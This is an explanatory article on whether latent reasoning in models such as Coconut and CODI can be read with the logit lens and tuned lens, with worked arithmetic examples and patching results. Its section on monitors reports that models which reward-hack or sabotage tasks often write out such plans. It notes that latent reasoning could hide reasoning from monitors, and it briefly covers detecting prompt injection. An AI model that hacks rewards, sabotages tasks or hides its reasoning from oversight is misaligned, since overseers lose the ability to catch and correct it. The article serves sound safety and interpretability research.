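# Can latent reasoning be interpreted? What the logit lens and the tuned lens show

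## What is latent reasoning, and what would it mean to interpret it?

Latent reasoning is multi-step computation that a language model does in vectors (lists of numbers) instead of words. Most reasoning models write their working as text before they answer. A latent reasoning model passes a few vectors from one step to the next and writes only the answer. This saves computing time but leaves no written working for a person to check. Interpreting latent reasoning means finding out what those vectors contain and how the model gets from them to its answer.

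Nearly all the evidence comes from small models. Researchers mostly use OpenAI's GPT-2 small (2019), which has about 124 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, which has roughly a billion. The exceptions include *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026), which covers a model with 4 billion parameters, and *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024), which goes up to 8 billion. The tasks are mostly school arithmetic and simple logic puzzles.

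### How a transformer produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words, numbers or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. It picks one, appends it to the sequence and starts again. Nearly all current language models use an architecture called the transformer. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes this architecture by following a single vector through the model.

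Each token first becomes a vector, 768 numbers long in GPT-2 small and 2,048 in Llama 3.2 1B. That vector passes through a stack of layers, 12 in GPT-2 small and 16 in Llama 3.2 1B. A layer does not replace the vector. It computes something from it and adds the result back in:

$$\mathbf{x}^{l} = \mathbf{x}^{l-1} + \mathrm{Attn}^{l} + \mathrm{FFN}^{l}$$

Here $\mathbf{x}^{l}$ is the vector at one position in the text after layer $l$, and the two added terms are the outputs of the layer's attention block and feed-forward block. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. They compare it to a communication channel, since it does no processing itself and every layer reads from it and adds to it. Whatever one layer adds stays there unless a later layer removes it.

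Attention moves information between positions, while the feed-forward block works on each position separately. At every position, the model multiplies the residual stream by learned matrices to get three vectors, a query, a key and a value. The better the current position's query matches an earlier position's key, the more that position's value contributes to the current residual stream. Earlier keys and values do not change as the text grows, so the software stores them in a key-value cache instead of recomputing them. The cache holds an entry for every layer at every earlier position.

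After the last layer, the model rescales the vector (the final normalisation) and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which gives one score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities. The logit lens applies these same steps to vectors from elsewhere in the model.

### One step without a word

Chain of thought means the reasoning steps that a model writes out as text before it answers. In a problem used as a case study in *CODI* (Shen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), Walt walks 4 miles on Monday and six times as far on Tuesday, and his total from Monday through Wednesday is 41 miles. How far did he walk on Wednesday? The written chain is 4×6=24, then 4+24=28, then 41−28=13. The numbers 24 and 28 are intermediate values, which a correct solution computes on the way to the answer.

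Writing them down lets the model carry out more operations in sequence than a single pass allows. During one pass, information only moves up through the layers, so the number of layers limits how many operations can follow one another. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, point out that in an ordinary transformer, a result from the upper layers can get back to the lower ones only through a written token. Once the model has written 28, the next pass starts with 28 as an input. They therefore describe the chain of thought as a form of working memory.

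It is a narrow sort of memory, though, because at the end of each pass a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers shrinks to a single token. A latent step skips that:

1. The model processes the question and then a special marker that opens latent reasoning.
2. At the marker's position, the last layer produces a vector as usual.
3. The model does not turn this vector into a word. It feeds the vector back in as the input at the next position, where a token's embedding would normally go.
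4. This repeats a fixed number of times, typically six. A closing marker then switches the model back to ordinary text, and it writes the answer.

Aswal, Palmeira Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, put one such step into two equations:

$$h_t = F_\theta\big(E(x),\, e_{1:t}\big)_{\text{last}}, \qquad e_{t+1} = g(h_t)$$

$E(x)$ stands for the embeddings of the prompt, $e_{1:t}$ for the vectors fed back so far, and $F_\theta$ for the whole transformer, which here returns only its output at the last position. That output is the latent vector, $h_t$. The function $g$ is any transformation applied to $h_t$ before it is fed back into the model. In some models, $g$ leaves $h_t$ unchanged.

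The latent positions also leave keys and values in the cache, so later positions, including the one that produces the answer, can attend to what each layer computed during a latent step. Information from a latent step can therefore reach later positions through both the vector that the model feeds back and the cache.

Papers number the latent vectors differently. Cywinski, Bussmann and colleagues, in *Can we interpret latent reasoning using current mechanistic interpretability tools?* (December 2025), trained a model with six latent iterations but count seven latent vectors, because the pass over the opening marker produces the first one. Shen and colleagues label that vector with the marker's name and start numbering at the next one, so their $z_2$ is the third latent vector. Dilgren and Wiegreffe, in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026), start numbering from zero.

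### Training Coconut and CODI

Most interpretability work on latent reasoning concerns two methods, Coconut and CODI. They share the loop above and differ in how the model learns to use it.

Coconut (short for "chain of continuous thought") comes from Hao and colleagues at Meta. They found that a GPT-2 model does not learn useful latent steps if training starts with fully latent reasoning. Trained that way, it solved 14.4% of the GSM8k arithmetic problems, compared with 34.1% when trained in stages. Staged training starts with complete written solutions, then replaces the written steps with latent vectors one step at a time, beginning with the first, until no written steps remain. For arithmetic, Hao and colleagues replaced each written step with two latent vectors over three stages, for six vectors in total, then deleted any remaining steps in a final stage. For logic puzzles, they used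 one vector per step and six stages.

At every stage, the training loss (the error that training reduces) covers only the remaining text, not the question or the latent positions. As Hao and colleagues stress, this trains a latent vector to help the model predict what comes next, not to resemble the step it replaced. For example, a vector that replaced "4×6=24" need not contain 24.

CODI relies on distillation, which normally means training one model, the student, to match another, the teacher. Shen and colleagues use a single model for both roles and train it on a weighted sum of three terms: the teacher's error, the student's error and a distance $D$ between the teacher's hidden state $t^{l}$ and the student's hidden state $s^{l}$, averaged over the layers $l$:

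$$D = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{l=1}^{M}\big|\,\mathrm{sg}[t^{l}] - s^{l}\,\big|$$

In the teacher role, the model learns to produce the written steps and the answer. In the student role, it goes through six latent steps and learns to produce only the answer. The last term pulls the student's hidden state towards the teacher's at each of the $M$ layers, but only at the colon in "The answer is:", just before the answer begins. The "sg" (stop-gradient) keeps this term from adjusting the teacher's side. Through attention, the teacher's hidden state at the colon reflects all the written steps, and the student has to reach a similar state through its latent vectors. Without this term, GPT-2's accuracy on GSM8k fell from 43.7% to 24.5%.

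Two details of CODI matter for reading its vectors. Shen and colleagues cut the last written step from the training text, because otherwise the teacher could copy the answer from that step to the colon. With the step left in, accuracy was 31.7%. For Walt's problem, the training text would contain 24 and 28 but not the subtraction that gives 13. CODI also has a small two-layer network, followed by a normalisation, between each latent vector and the next input. This is its $g$; Coconut has none. Removing the network lowers accuracy by only about one percentage point. With the network in place, though, the vector that leaves the last layer is not the one that enters the next position, and a tool can give different readings for the two.

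Both methods train models on written solutions. Cywinski and colleagues suspect that this nudges CODI's latent vectors towards a format that resembles words, and that a model trained purely by reinforcement learning, without written solutions, might develop latent reasoning that is much harder to interpret.

In Coconut and CODI, each latent step adds a position to the sequence that later positions can attend to. Models with depth recurrence instead run the same layers repeatedly on a position, refining its vector without adding latent positions.

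### The tasks

GSM8k is a collection of grade-school arithmetic word problems like the one about Walt. Its training set is small, so researchers train on GSM8k-Aug, an expanded version that GPT-4 helped generate, and usually reduce the solutions to equations.

PrOntoQA and ProsQA are logic puzzles with made-up words. One ProsQA question asks whether Tom is a lempus or a scrompus. It includes the facts "Tom is a terpus", "Every terpus is a brimpus" and "Every brimpus is a lempus", mixed in with some twenty irrelevant ones. Hao and colleagues built ProsQA by generating random networks of such facts, with an average of 23 names and 36 links between them. In these networks, a path leads from Tom to the right category, and none leads to the wrong one. PrOntoQA works the same way but has fewer distracting branches.

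| Dataset | Form of the question | Steps | Training / test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8k-Aug | word problem with a numerical answer | 1–8 | 385,620 / 1,319 (GSM8k's own test set) |
| PrOntoQA | true or false | 6 | 9,000 / 800 |
| ProsQA | one of two categories | 3–6 | 17,886 / 500 |

The logic puzzles have two possible answers, so guessing gets half of them right. They are also less useful for studying whether intermediate values can be read from latent vectors. "Brimpus" already appears in the question, so finding it in a latent vector could be weak evidence that the model computed it. The 28 in Walt's problem appears nowhere in the question, so the model must have computed it.

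### Three standards of interpretation

Suppose a tool applied to a latent vector from Walt's problem returns 28. The weakest conclusion is that 28 is decodable, meaning that a tool can recover it from the vector, whether or not the model uses it.

A common tool for testing this is the linear probe, which *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced. It is a simple classifier,

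$$\hat{y} = g(W h + b),$$

where $h$ is an internal vector, $\hat{y}$ is the probe's guess about some property, and $g$ here just converts scores into a prediction. A researcher collects vectors from many problems, labels each with the property (say, whether the running total is above 20), fits $W$ and $b$ on some of them and measures accuracy on the rest. The probe is deliberately weak. A bigger network might work out the running total itself from traces of 4 and 6, and its success would then tell us little about the vector.

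Even a very accurate probe doesn't show whether the model depends on the property, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes. The model might compute 28 but get its answer another way, for example directly from the numbers in the question, which remain available through the cache. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) also points out that probes mainly help people who already know what to look for. This is easy to know in arithmetic, where people can look for the intermediate values in the correct solution, but it would be much harder for a model planning a long software project.

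A stronger claim is that the value affects the answer. Testing this requires changing the vector, and the standard method is activation patching, which replaces an internal vector with one from another run and measures how the output changes. *PatchLens* (2026) explains it with two prompts. A model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter saves the internal vectors from the Eiffel Tower run, then runs the Colosseum prompt with one vector, at one layer and position, replaced by its saved counterpart. If the output shifts towards "Paris", the saved vector carried enough information to change the city.

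The swap can go in either direction. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) distinguishes putting a vector from a good run into a corrupted run, to see what restores the behaviour, from putting a vector from a corrupted run into a good run, to see what breaks it. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) treats the first, roughly, as a test of whether a component is sufficient and the second as a test of whether it is necessary. The two tests can give different results. For example, if a model stores 28 in two places, corrupting one copy may change nothing, even though the model normally uses both.

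In Walt's problem, the experimenter could replace the vector that seems to hold 28 with one from a problem where the running total is 30. If the model uses the value, its answer should change from 13 to 11. A wrong answer alone would not show this, because almost any damage can produce one, which is why Cywinski and colleagues include swaps with random vectors. The extent of the swap also matters, because replacing only the vector that the model feeds back leaves the cached keys and values from the step that produced it unchanged.

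Knowing the whole procedure is much harder. Elhage and colleagues compare it to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. For Walt's problem, it would mean knowing which attention heads fetch the 4 and the 6, which layers multiply them, how the product gets to the next step, and what happens when the problem is structured differently. When Elhage and colleagues set out this goal in 2021, they studied transformers with at most two layers and no feed-forward blocks.

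Patching alone can show that a vector matters, but not what computation produced it or whether latent reasoning was involved. Aswal and colleagues therefore also ask for matched controls, which are comparison models that share the training but lack the mechanism under test. If a model that never feeds its vectors back gives the same readings, those readings are poor evidence about what the feedback does.

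### Why monitors care

Much of the interest in these questions comes from AI safety. Korbak and colleagues argue that written reasoning gives developers an unusual opportunity because an automated monitor can read it and flag signs of misbehaviour before the model acts. Models that exploit flaws in their training or sabotage a task often write out the plan explicitly ("Let's hack"). Monitoring is imperfect because the text can leave out important parts of the reasoning. But a model that reasons in latent vectors might not need to write any of it down, and Korbak and colleagues warn that developers would then lose this safety advantage.

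Decodability may be enough for a monitor, which needs a reliable trace of the behaviour it watches for but not necessarily the full procedure. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, tested this on versions of Llama 3.2 1B, including a CODI model. They added the correct answer to some questions as a user's guess and asked whether a monitor could tell when this hint had changed the model's answer. On arithmetic, a model with written reasoning often revealed that it had relied on the hint, because its answer contradicted its own last calculation in 79% of the cases where it had done so and in 4% of the others. The CODI model writes no calculations, but when they turned its latent vectors into text with the logit lens and trained a second language model to read the result, detection was about as good as with written reasoning.

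On commonsense questions, the lens produced mostly unreadable fragments, and the same approach brought no such gain. Probes did better on these questions, but the most consistent ones used the model's internal state at the answer, after the latent steps had ended. The hint-following was also somewhat artificial, because Ferreira and colleagues first had to train the models to do it. The original CODI model for arithmetic did worse when it was given the correct answer than when it wasn't.

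## How do the logit lens and the tuned lens turn a vector into words?

The logit lens applies a transformer's own output steps, the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix, to a vector from any layer. The tuned lens applies the same steps after adjusting the vector with a correction learned separately for each layer. Researchers developed both tools on ordinary language models, which, unlike latent reasoning models, predict a word at every position.

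### The logit lens

For an internal vector $h$, the logit lens is

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h)\big),$$

where norm is the model's final normalisation and $W_U$ is its unembedding matrix. The matrix has one row per token (50,257 rows in GPT-2), and a token's score is the dot product of its row with the normalised vector. Roughly speaking, a token scores highly when the vector points in the direction of its row. The softmax turns each score $z_v$ into a probability, $e^{z_v}/\sum_u e^{z_u}$. None of this needs training.

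The vector after the last layer equals $h$ plus everything the later layers add. The logit lens leaves out those additions, so it gives the prediction the model would make if the later layers added nothing.

The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in *interpreting GPT* (2020), using the largest GPT-2 model, which has 48 layers. On the abstract of the GPT-3 paper, the lens often gave nonsense in the earliest layers, then words of roughly the right kind, then better guesses. For example, after "We train GPT-3, an aut", an early guess would have completed the word as "autoreceptor", and the guesses in later layers settled on "autoregressive". The model's final choice was usually among the top candidates by the middle layers.

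Multiplying a vector from a middle layer by $W_U$ might not give meaningful results. As nostalgebraist points out, a model could do exactly the same computation while rotating its vectors at every layer. The vectors would keep all their information, but $W_U$ would no longer decode them correctly. Such rotations are less likely because each layer of a transformer adds to its input instead of replacing it, so the coordinates stay the same by default. Training also usually penalises large weights, which favours many small changes over a few big ones.

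Some models depart from these tendencies. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) reports that the plain logit lens had a decoding accuracy of only about 5–8% in the middle layers, and that a learned linear correction raised it to 30–36%.

### The tuned lens

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, proposed such a correction. They call it a translator, and each layer $\ell$ gets its own:

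$$h \;\rightarrow\; h + A_\ell h + b_\ell$$

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h + A_\ell h + b_\ell)\big)$$

$A_\ell$ is a square matrix and $b_\ell$ is a fixed vector. Training starts with both at zero, which makes the tuned lens identical to the logit lens. (The 2023 paper equivalently writes $h + A_\ell h$ as a single matrix times $h$, with the matrix starting as the identity.) In GPT-2 small, each layer's translator has about 590,000 learned numbers. A new unembedding matrix for each layer would have over 38 million per layer.

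The vector $b_\ell$ can supply what the later layers add on average, which the logit lens leaves out. The matrix $A_\ell$ corrects for changes of coordinates. Representations may rotate or stretch from layer to layer, according to the documentation for *Tuned Lens*, FAR and EleutherAI's software library for the method.

To train a translator, Belrose and colleagues run text through the model without changing the model's own weights. At each position they compare the lens's probabilities, $q$, with the model's final-layer probabilities, $p$, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

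$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_v p(v)\,\log_2\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

The sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. The divergence is zero when the two distributions match and grows as $q$ gives too little probability to tokens that $p$ favours. With a base-2 logarithm, the unit is bits. Training adjusts $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to minimise the average divergence.

Each translator is trained to match the model's own prediction, whether or not that prediction is correct. Belrose and colleagues chose this target so that training would not reward a translator for learning things the model hasn't learned. Training took 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each, and they could train a full set of translators in under an hour on a machine with eight GPUs.

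### A worked example

Cywinski and colleagues use a problem in which a team of 3 recruits 5 new members, and then each current member recruits 2 more people. The intermediate values are 8 and 16, and the answer is 24. A toy model for this problem could have vectors of only two numbers, a vocabulary of just those three tokens and, to keep the arithmetic short, no normalisation. At some middle layer, its vector is $h = (1, 0.2)$.

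The logit lens multiplies $h$ by each token's row. The score for 24 is $1.5 \times 1 + 1.5 \times 0.2 = 1.8$. If training has given the tuned lens a translator with $A = 0$ and $b = (0, 0.8)$, the vector becomes $(1, 1)$ before the multiplication.

| Token | Row of $W_U$ | Logit lens score | Probability | Tuned lens score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | (2, 0) | 2.0 | 0.49 | 2.0 | 0.21 |
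| 16 | (0, 2) | 0.4 | 0.10 | 2.0 | 0.21 |
| 24 | (1.5, 1.5) | 1.8 | 0.41 | 3.0 | 0.58 |

The top token is 8 under the logit lens and 24 under the tuned lens. Both readings are correct, but they measure different things. The logit lens shows which token the vector resembles in the model's output coordinates, while the tuned lens estimates what the model will predict once the remaining layers have run. If the final layer gives probabilities of 0.10, 0.10 and 0.80, the tuned lens reading is closer to that distribution, with a KL divergence of 0.16 bits compared with 0.55 bits for the logit lens.

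That doesn't make the tuned lens's output a better description of $h$. The two lenses differ here only because of $b$, which raises the scores of 16 and 24 by 1.6 and 1.2 whatever $h$ contains. The tuned lens is better for predicting the model's final answer, but someone using it could easily miss the intermediate value 8, which the logit lens would reveal. A nonzero $A$ would make the correction depend on $h$, but training would still fit it to the final prediction.

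### How well the lenses did on ordinary text

In 2023, Belrose and colleagues compared the lenses on the open models of the time, with up to 20 billion parameters. The logit lens worked reasonably well on GPT-2 but badly on several other models. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, it gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, the lens's top token was often the input token in more than half of the layers.

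The logit lens also favoured some tokens systematically. To measure this, Belrose and colleagues averaged the lens's predictions over a large body of text and compared the result with the model's average output. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two differed by 4 to 5 bits. By the same measure, the outputs of Pythia models with 160 million and 12 billion parameters differed by 0.0068 bits.

The tuned lens had far less of this skew. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly probabilities predict the next token, was also consistently much lower than the logit lens's. A translator trained for one layer usually worked on neighbouring layers, with modestly worse predictions. Translators trained on LLaMA 13B also worked on Vicuna 13B, a chat model made from it, with predictions worse by at most 0.3 bits per byte of text.

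Belrose and colleagues also tested whether the sequence of readings across layers could reveal a prompt injection, an instruction hidden in the input to make the model give a wrong answer. Detection was perfect or nearly perfect on five of nine tasks. A simpler method, which measures how unusual a middle layer's vector is, did about as well, and the tuned lens beat it on only one task.

Most of these measurements score a lens on how well it agrees with the model's output, which is what translators learn to do. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) ran a test more relevant to latent reasoning. They gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 six kinds of prompts that require a known intermediate concept that is neither in the prompt nor the next word, and checked how high each lens ranked that concept. The tuned lens did worse than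 the logit lens.

In one example from Gurnee and colleagues, Mars is the intermediate step and "red" is the answer. The logit lens gave fragments in the lower layers, then Mars, then "red". The tuned lens gave "red" from about 38% of the way up the model. Mars appeared in some layers, but at lower ranks. They conclude that the tuned lens tends to skip ahead to the output, much as it does in the toy example.

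They also found that the translators' matrices had almost no effect in roughly the first third of the layers. The tuned lens's advantage there came only from the constant $b$, which is the same for every input. This may help explain why *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) found that common tokens dominate the tuned lens's top readings in early layers but not the logit lens's.

The tuned lens may still sometimes find an intermediate step. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (Hong, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) uses it to check whether a model recalls Justin Bieber when asked for the mother of Hailey Bieber's spouse.

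### Reading a latent reasoning model

Researchers usually lay out lens readings as a grid, with a row for each layer and a column for each position. Each cell shows the top token and is coloured by a number such as that token's probability. In a latent reasoning model, the columns of interest are the latent positions. The CODI model that Cywinski and colleagues studied has 16 layers and seven latent vectors, so the grid for its latent positions has 112 cells. A reader can go up a column to follow the computation within one latent step, or across a row to compare one layer at successive steps.

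In the top row, the logit lens is exact. It skips no layers there, so it gives the same word prediction the model would have made if it had output a word instead of feeding the vector back. The tuned lens is trained to match the last layer's output, so there is nothing to correct in this row, and the standard software trains no translator for that layer. The two lenses can therefore disagree only in lower rows.

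Dilgren and Wiegreffe use only the top row but look at the ten highest-scoring tokens in each cell. In one of their problems, Carmen takes 10 minutes to finish a crossword and 5 to finish a sudoku, and solves 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus. The solution is 10×3=30, 5×8=40 and 30+40=70. In a Coconut model based on GPT-2 small, the top token is 30 at the second latent vector, 40 at the fifth and 70 at the seventh. (In Dilgren and Wiegreffe's numbering, these are vectors 1, 4 and 6.)

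The lower-ranked tokens are also informative. At the fourth vector, the top token is a marker that normally comes just before the final answer, but 5 and 8 rank second and third, and the next vector gives their product.

A grid can also be reduced to a single curve. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026), which studies small CODI-style models trained on modular arithmetic, averages the probability that the logit lens gives to the correct intermediate value over all layers. Plotting this average against position shows at which positions the value becomes readable, but not in which layers.

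In Coconut, the last layer's output at one latent position becomes the first layer's input at the next, so the bottom of each column is likely to resemble the top of the column before it. If the logit lens shows 30 in an early layer, the number may be left over from the previous step. In CODI, a small network changes the vector between steps, so the carry-over may look different.

### Why latent positions are harder to read

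During ordinary training, the model predicts the next token at every position, and the loss compares that prediction with the token that actually follows. This gives the last layer's scores a clear meaning. At a latent position, there is no actual next token to compare with. *Learning When to Stop* (2025) notes that the usual word-prediction loss therefore cannot apply to CODI's latent steps. Training shapes the latent vectors indirectly, through their effect on later positions. In Coconut, the loss depends on the text that follows the latent steps, while in CODI it depends on the answer and on how closely the hidden state just before the answer matches the teacher's.

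The logit lens reads a latent vector as if it were a word prediction, but nothing forces the two to use the same coordinates. They may do so anyway, because the same weights also produce text. CODI learns to write out its steps while it learns to reason without writing them, and Coconut starts as a model that writes them. The readings look more orderly than noise. In Dilgren and Wiegreffe's Coconut models, the top ten tokens at a latent position hold at least 90% of the probability on a typical arithmetic problem. The training method doesn't guarantee this, so they had to measure it.

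A further problem with the tuned lens is choosing what to train the translators on. One option is the latent positions themselves, but then the target is a word prediction that the model never uses and that training never checked. At the fourth latent vector in Carmen's problem, for example, a perfectly trained translator would show the answer marker in every layer, even if a middle layer clearly held a number.

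The other option is to train the translators on ordinary text and apply them to latent positions, where the vectors may behave differently. Translators transferred successfully from LLaMA to Vicuna, but this is only weak evidence that they would work on latent positions, since both models predict a word at every position. The LessWrong post *latent reasoning sprint 1 tuned lens and logit lens on codi* tried both options on the same CODI model and got different readings.

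*Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) points out that the text used to fit a lens can also affect which tokens it produces. A lens fitted to arithmetic solutions might therefore produce numbers more often.

### Limits of both lenses

Both lenses describe a vector with single tokens. Gurnee and colleagues give "blackmail" and "photosynthesis" as examples of words that take up more than one token and so have no row of their own. Numbers that the vocabulary splits into pieces don't have one either. A token can also have more than one meaning. *Sparse Readout Prism* uses the sentence "The programmer reproduced the crash and filed a", where the score for "bug" doesn't distinguish a software fault from an insect. In Carmen's problem, a reading of 8 wouldn't show whether the model is storing the number of sudokus or has computed an 8 for some other purpose. A relation such as "multiply these two and add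 the result to the earlier total" has no token at all.

Information that isn't aligned with any one token is easy to miss. GPT-2 small's unembedding matrix has 50,257 rows, one per token, in a space of 768 dimensions, so nearly every direction changes some scores. But a direction unrelated to any particular row changes many scores slightly, and no word stands out. The final normalisation also discards the vector's length, so a lens cannot show anything the model encodes in that length.

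An example from *interpreting GPT* shows how much a lens can miss. The prompt mentions one thing that people mean when they say "plasma", then starts a second sentence that repeats "when people say". At that point GPT-2 correctly predicted "plasma", but the logit lens ranked the word low until the last few layers. Until then, the model must have kept some record of the word in a form that the lens didn't show at that position.

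*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) found a more systematic gap with function vectors, which make a model perform a task when added to the residual stream. Adding the vector for naming a country's capital to a Llama model produced an accuracy of 88%, while both lenses had a top-ten accuracy of 5.6%. The logit lens failed in this way for 14 combinations of task and model, and the tuned lens also failed for 13 of them. The study used simpler translators than the standard ones, which could stretch and shift each coordinate but not mix coordinates, so a full tuned lens might have closed some of the gaps.

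Conversely, a token can score highly without affecting the answer. A high score shows only that the vector points towards the token's row. *PatchLens* notes that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10. Gurnee and colleagues caution that a lens can show a concept without finding the direction the model uses to compute. They developed an alternative, the Jacobian lens, from the average effect of a layer's vector on current and later outputs.

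Belrose and colleagues tested whether the tuned lens depends on directions that also affect the model's predictions. At one layer of a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, they searched for the directions whose removal changed the lens's output most. They then removed each direction from the model, replacing the vector's component along it with an average value, and measured the change in the model's final prediction. The two effects had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction had a large effect on the lens's output but a small effect on the model's prediction.

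This is good evidence that translators don't rely mainly on irrelevant features. But the evidence is averaged over ordinary text, so it cannot show that the model used the 30 in one particular latent vector. Testing that requires changing the vector and checking how the answer changes, if at all.

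## What does the logit lens find when a model solves a three-step problem in latent steps?

On arithmetic problems with two intermediate values, the logit lens finds one value in a CODI model's third latent vector and the other in its fifth, but it doesn't find the final answer. Cywinski and colleagues reported this in December 2025 after a short research sprint. They also replaced the vectors to test whether the model uses the values, and found that it relies on them only partly, since it can also work out some of the answer directly from the question.

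### The model and the problems

Cywinski and colleagues trained their CODI model from the instruction-following version of Llama 3.2 1B, on GSM8k and on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. The model runs six latent iterations. The closing marker takes the position after the last one, so the seventh latent vector never goes back into the model.

For their tests they wrote 20 templates, each a short story that takes three arithmetic steps, and filled them with numbers from 1 to 10. Most of the results come from 1,000 of these prompts. One of them is the team problem from the previous section, in which a team of 3 recruits 5 members and each current member then recruits 2 more:

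$$3 + 5 = 8, \qquad 8 \times 2 = 16, \qquad 8 + 16 = 24$$

The question contains none of the three results. A model that works step by step also has to keep the 8 available, because it uses the 8 first to get 16 and again in the final sum.

Templated problems are much easier to analyze than ordinary GSM8k problems. They all have the same number of steps, so the same kind of value should appear at the same position in each, and vectors from one problem can replace vectors from another.

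### 8 and 16, but not 24

Cywinski and colleagues used the logit lens to find the most likely token at every layer and latent position. For the team problem, 8 stands out at the third latent vector and 16 at the fifth. At most other layers and positions, the top token has very low probability and no clear meaning.

As in this example, the last layer gave a high probability to the first intermediate value at the third vector and to the second at the fifth across the full set of templated prompts. *latent reasoning sprint 1 tuned lens and logit lens on codi* repeated the team problem on the public version of the model, and the plain logit lens again showed only 8 and 16. However, the post gives the answer as 10 instead of 24, and its tuned lens gave different results.

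Shen and colleagues had already seen a similar pattern on ordinary GSM8k problems when they introduced CODI. In their case study, a seemingly meaningless vector separated each intermediate result from the next. They guessed these vectors were placeholders or transitional states, since a transformer may need more than one pass to finish a calculation. They also checked the five highest-ranked tokens on problems the model had answered correctly. The intermediate results matched the reference solution 97.1% of the time for problems with one such result and 75.0% for problems with three. The alternation also fits the hypothesis that latent steps alternate between storing and computing, which *Scratchpad Thinking* proposed at about the same time from work on GPT-2 small.

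The intermediate values had a high probability even when the model's answer was wrong. Wrong answers were common, as the model's normal accuracy in one of the later tests was only about 55%. The model may get 8 and 16 right and then fail to add them, or the wrong answers may come from a different calculation that doesn't use these values. The lens can't distinguish between these explanations, and in either case, detecting the correct 8 and 16 would give a monitor little reason to trust the answer.

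On more varied problems, the latent vectors do contain some evidence of wrong answers. Dilgren and Wiegreffe searched the latent vectors of Coconut and CODI models for complete correct solutions to problems in the GSM8k test set. They found one in 24% to 36% of the problems that the models got wrong, and in those cases the vectors encoded an incorrect solution more strongly than the correct one.

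### Why 24 is missing

Cywinski and colleagues attribute the missing 24 to CODI's training data, which leave out the last written step. For the team problem, the training text would give 3+5=8 and 8×2=16 and then go straight to "The answer is: 24", so it would not train the model to produce 24 as a reasoning step.

A larger reproduction shows this habit in its written reasoning. *CODI-Qwen3-8B (answer-only)*, posted by cds-jb on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, describes a CODI model built on Qwen3-8B, which has about 8 billion parameters, using the training code from the December 2025 study. In one test problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. When cds-jb asked the model to write out its reasoning, it wrote 3+4=7 and 16−7=9, then answered $18 without writing the last step, 9×2.

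Coconut is a useful comparison because its method doesn't call for cutting the last step. In Carmen's puzzle problem from the previous section, the top token at Coconut's last latent vector was 70, the final answer. This fits the explanation, but Coconut and CODI differ in too many other ways for the result to confirm it. Cywinski and colleagues didn't run a direct test, which would train two CODI models, one with the last step and one without, and compare their readings.

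Even if the explanation is right, the model may already hold part of the final sum in a form that the lens misses.

### Stopping the latent steps early

Cywinski and colleagues tested how many latent steps the model needs by inserting the closing marker after fewer iterations and measuring accuracy. Accuracy rose sharply and peaked at the fifth iteration, even though they had trained the model to use six. They take this as a sign that the model uses at least the first four latent vectors and doesn't need the last iteration.

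The timing fits the lens readings. The fifth vector, which seems to hold 16, becomes an input only at the fifth iteration. If latent reasoning stops after four iterations, the model produces this vector and then discards it.

Still, a rise in accuracy shows that an iteration helps, but not what it contributes. Stopping early also puts the model in a situation that didn't occur in training, which could lower accuracy by itself. In cds-jb's reproduction, keeping one latent vector gave lower accuracy than keeping none, which is some evidence of this.

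The table gives cds-jb's results on the 1,319 GSM8k test problems. With all its latent vectors intact, the model scored 52.0%. cds-jb counts six latent vectors instead of seven. In the last column, the replacement vector comes from a different GSM8k problem.

| Latent vector | Accuracy when the model keeps only the vectors up to this one | Accuracy without this one | Accuracy with this one replaced |
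|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0% | – | – |
| 1 | 44.5% | 49.3% | 52.2% |
| 2 | 46.6% | 52.2% | 52.5% |
| 3 | 47.6% | 48.4% | 46.9% |
| 4 | 50.1% | 48.6% | 47.6% |
| 5 | 51.1% | 50.5% | 51.1% |
| 6 | 52.0% | 51.1% | 50.6% |

With this many problems, each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points, so differences of about a point could easily be due to chance. The third and fourth vectors matter most on both single-vector tests. The sixth adds little, as in the smaller model. The fifth matters less than the December 2025 results might suggest, but GSM8k problems vary in length, so their intermediate values may not fall at the same positions in every problem.

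### Swapping in vectors from other problems

The logit lens can read a value at a position where changing it doesn't affect the answer. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* tested a three-layer CODI-style model on problems with one intermediate value, which the lens could read at all six latent steps. The researchers then corrupted one of the numbers used to compute that value and restored the original vectors one position at a time. Restoring the opening marker or an early latent step brought back the correct answer, but restoring a later step had no effect.

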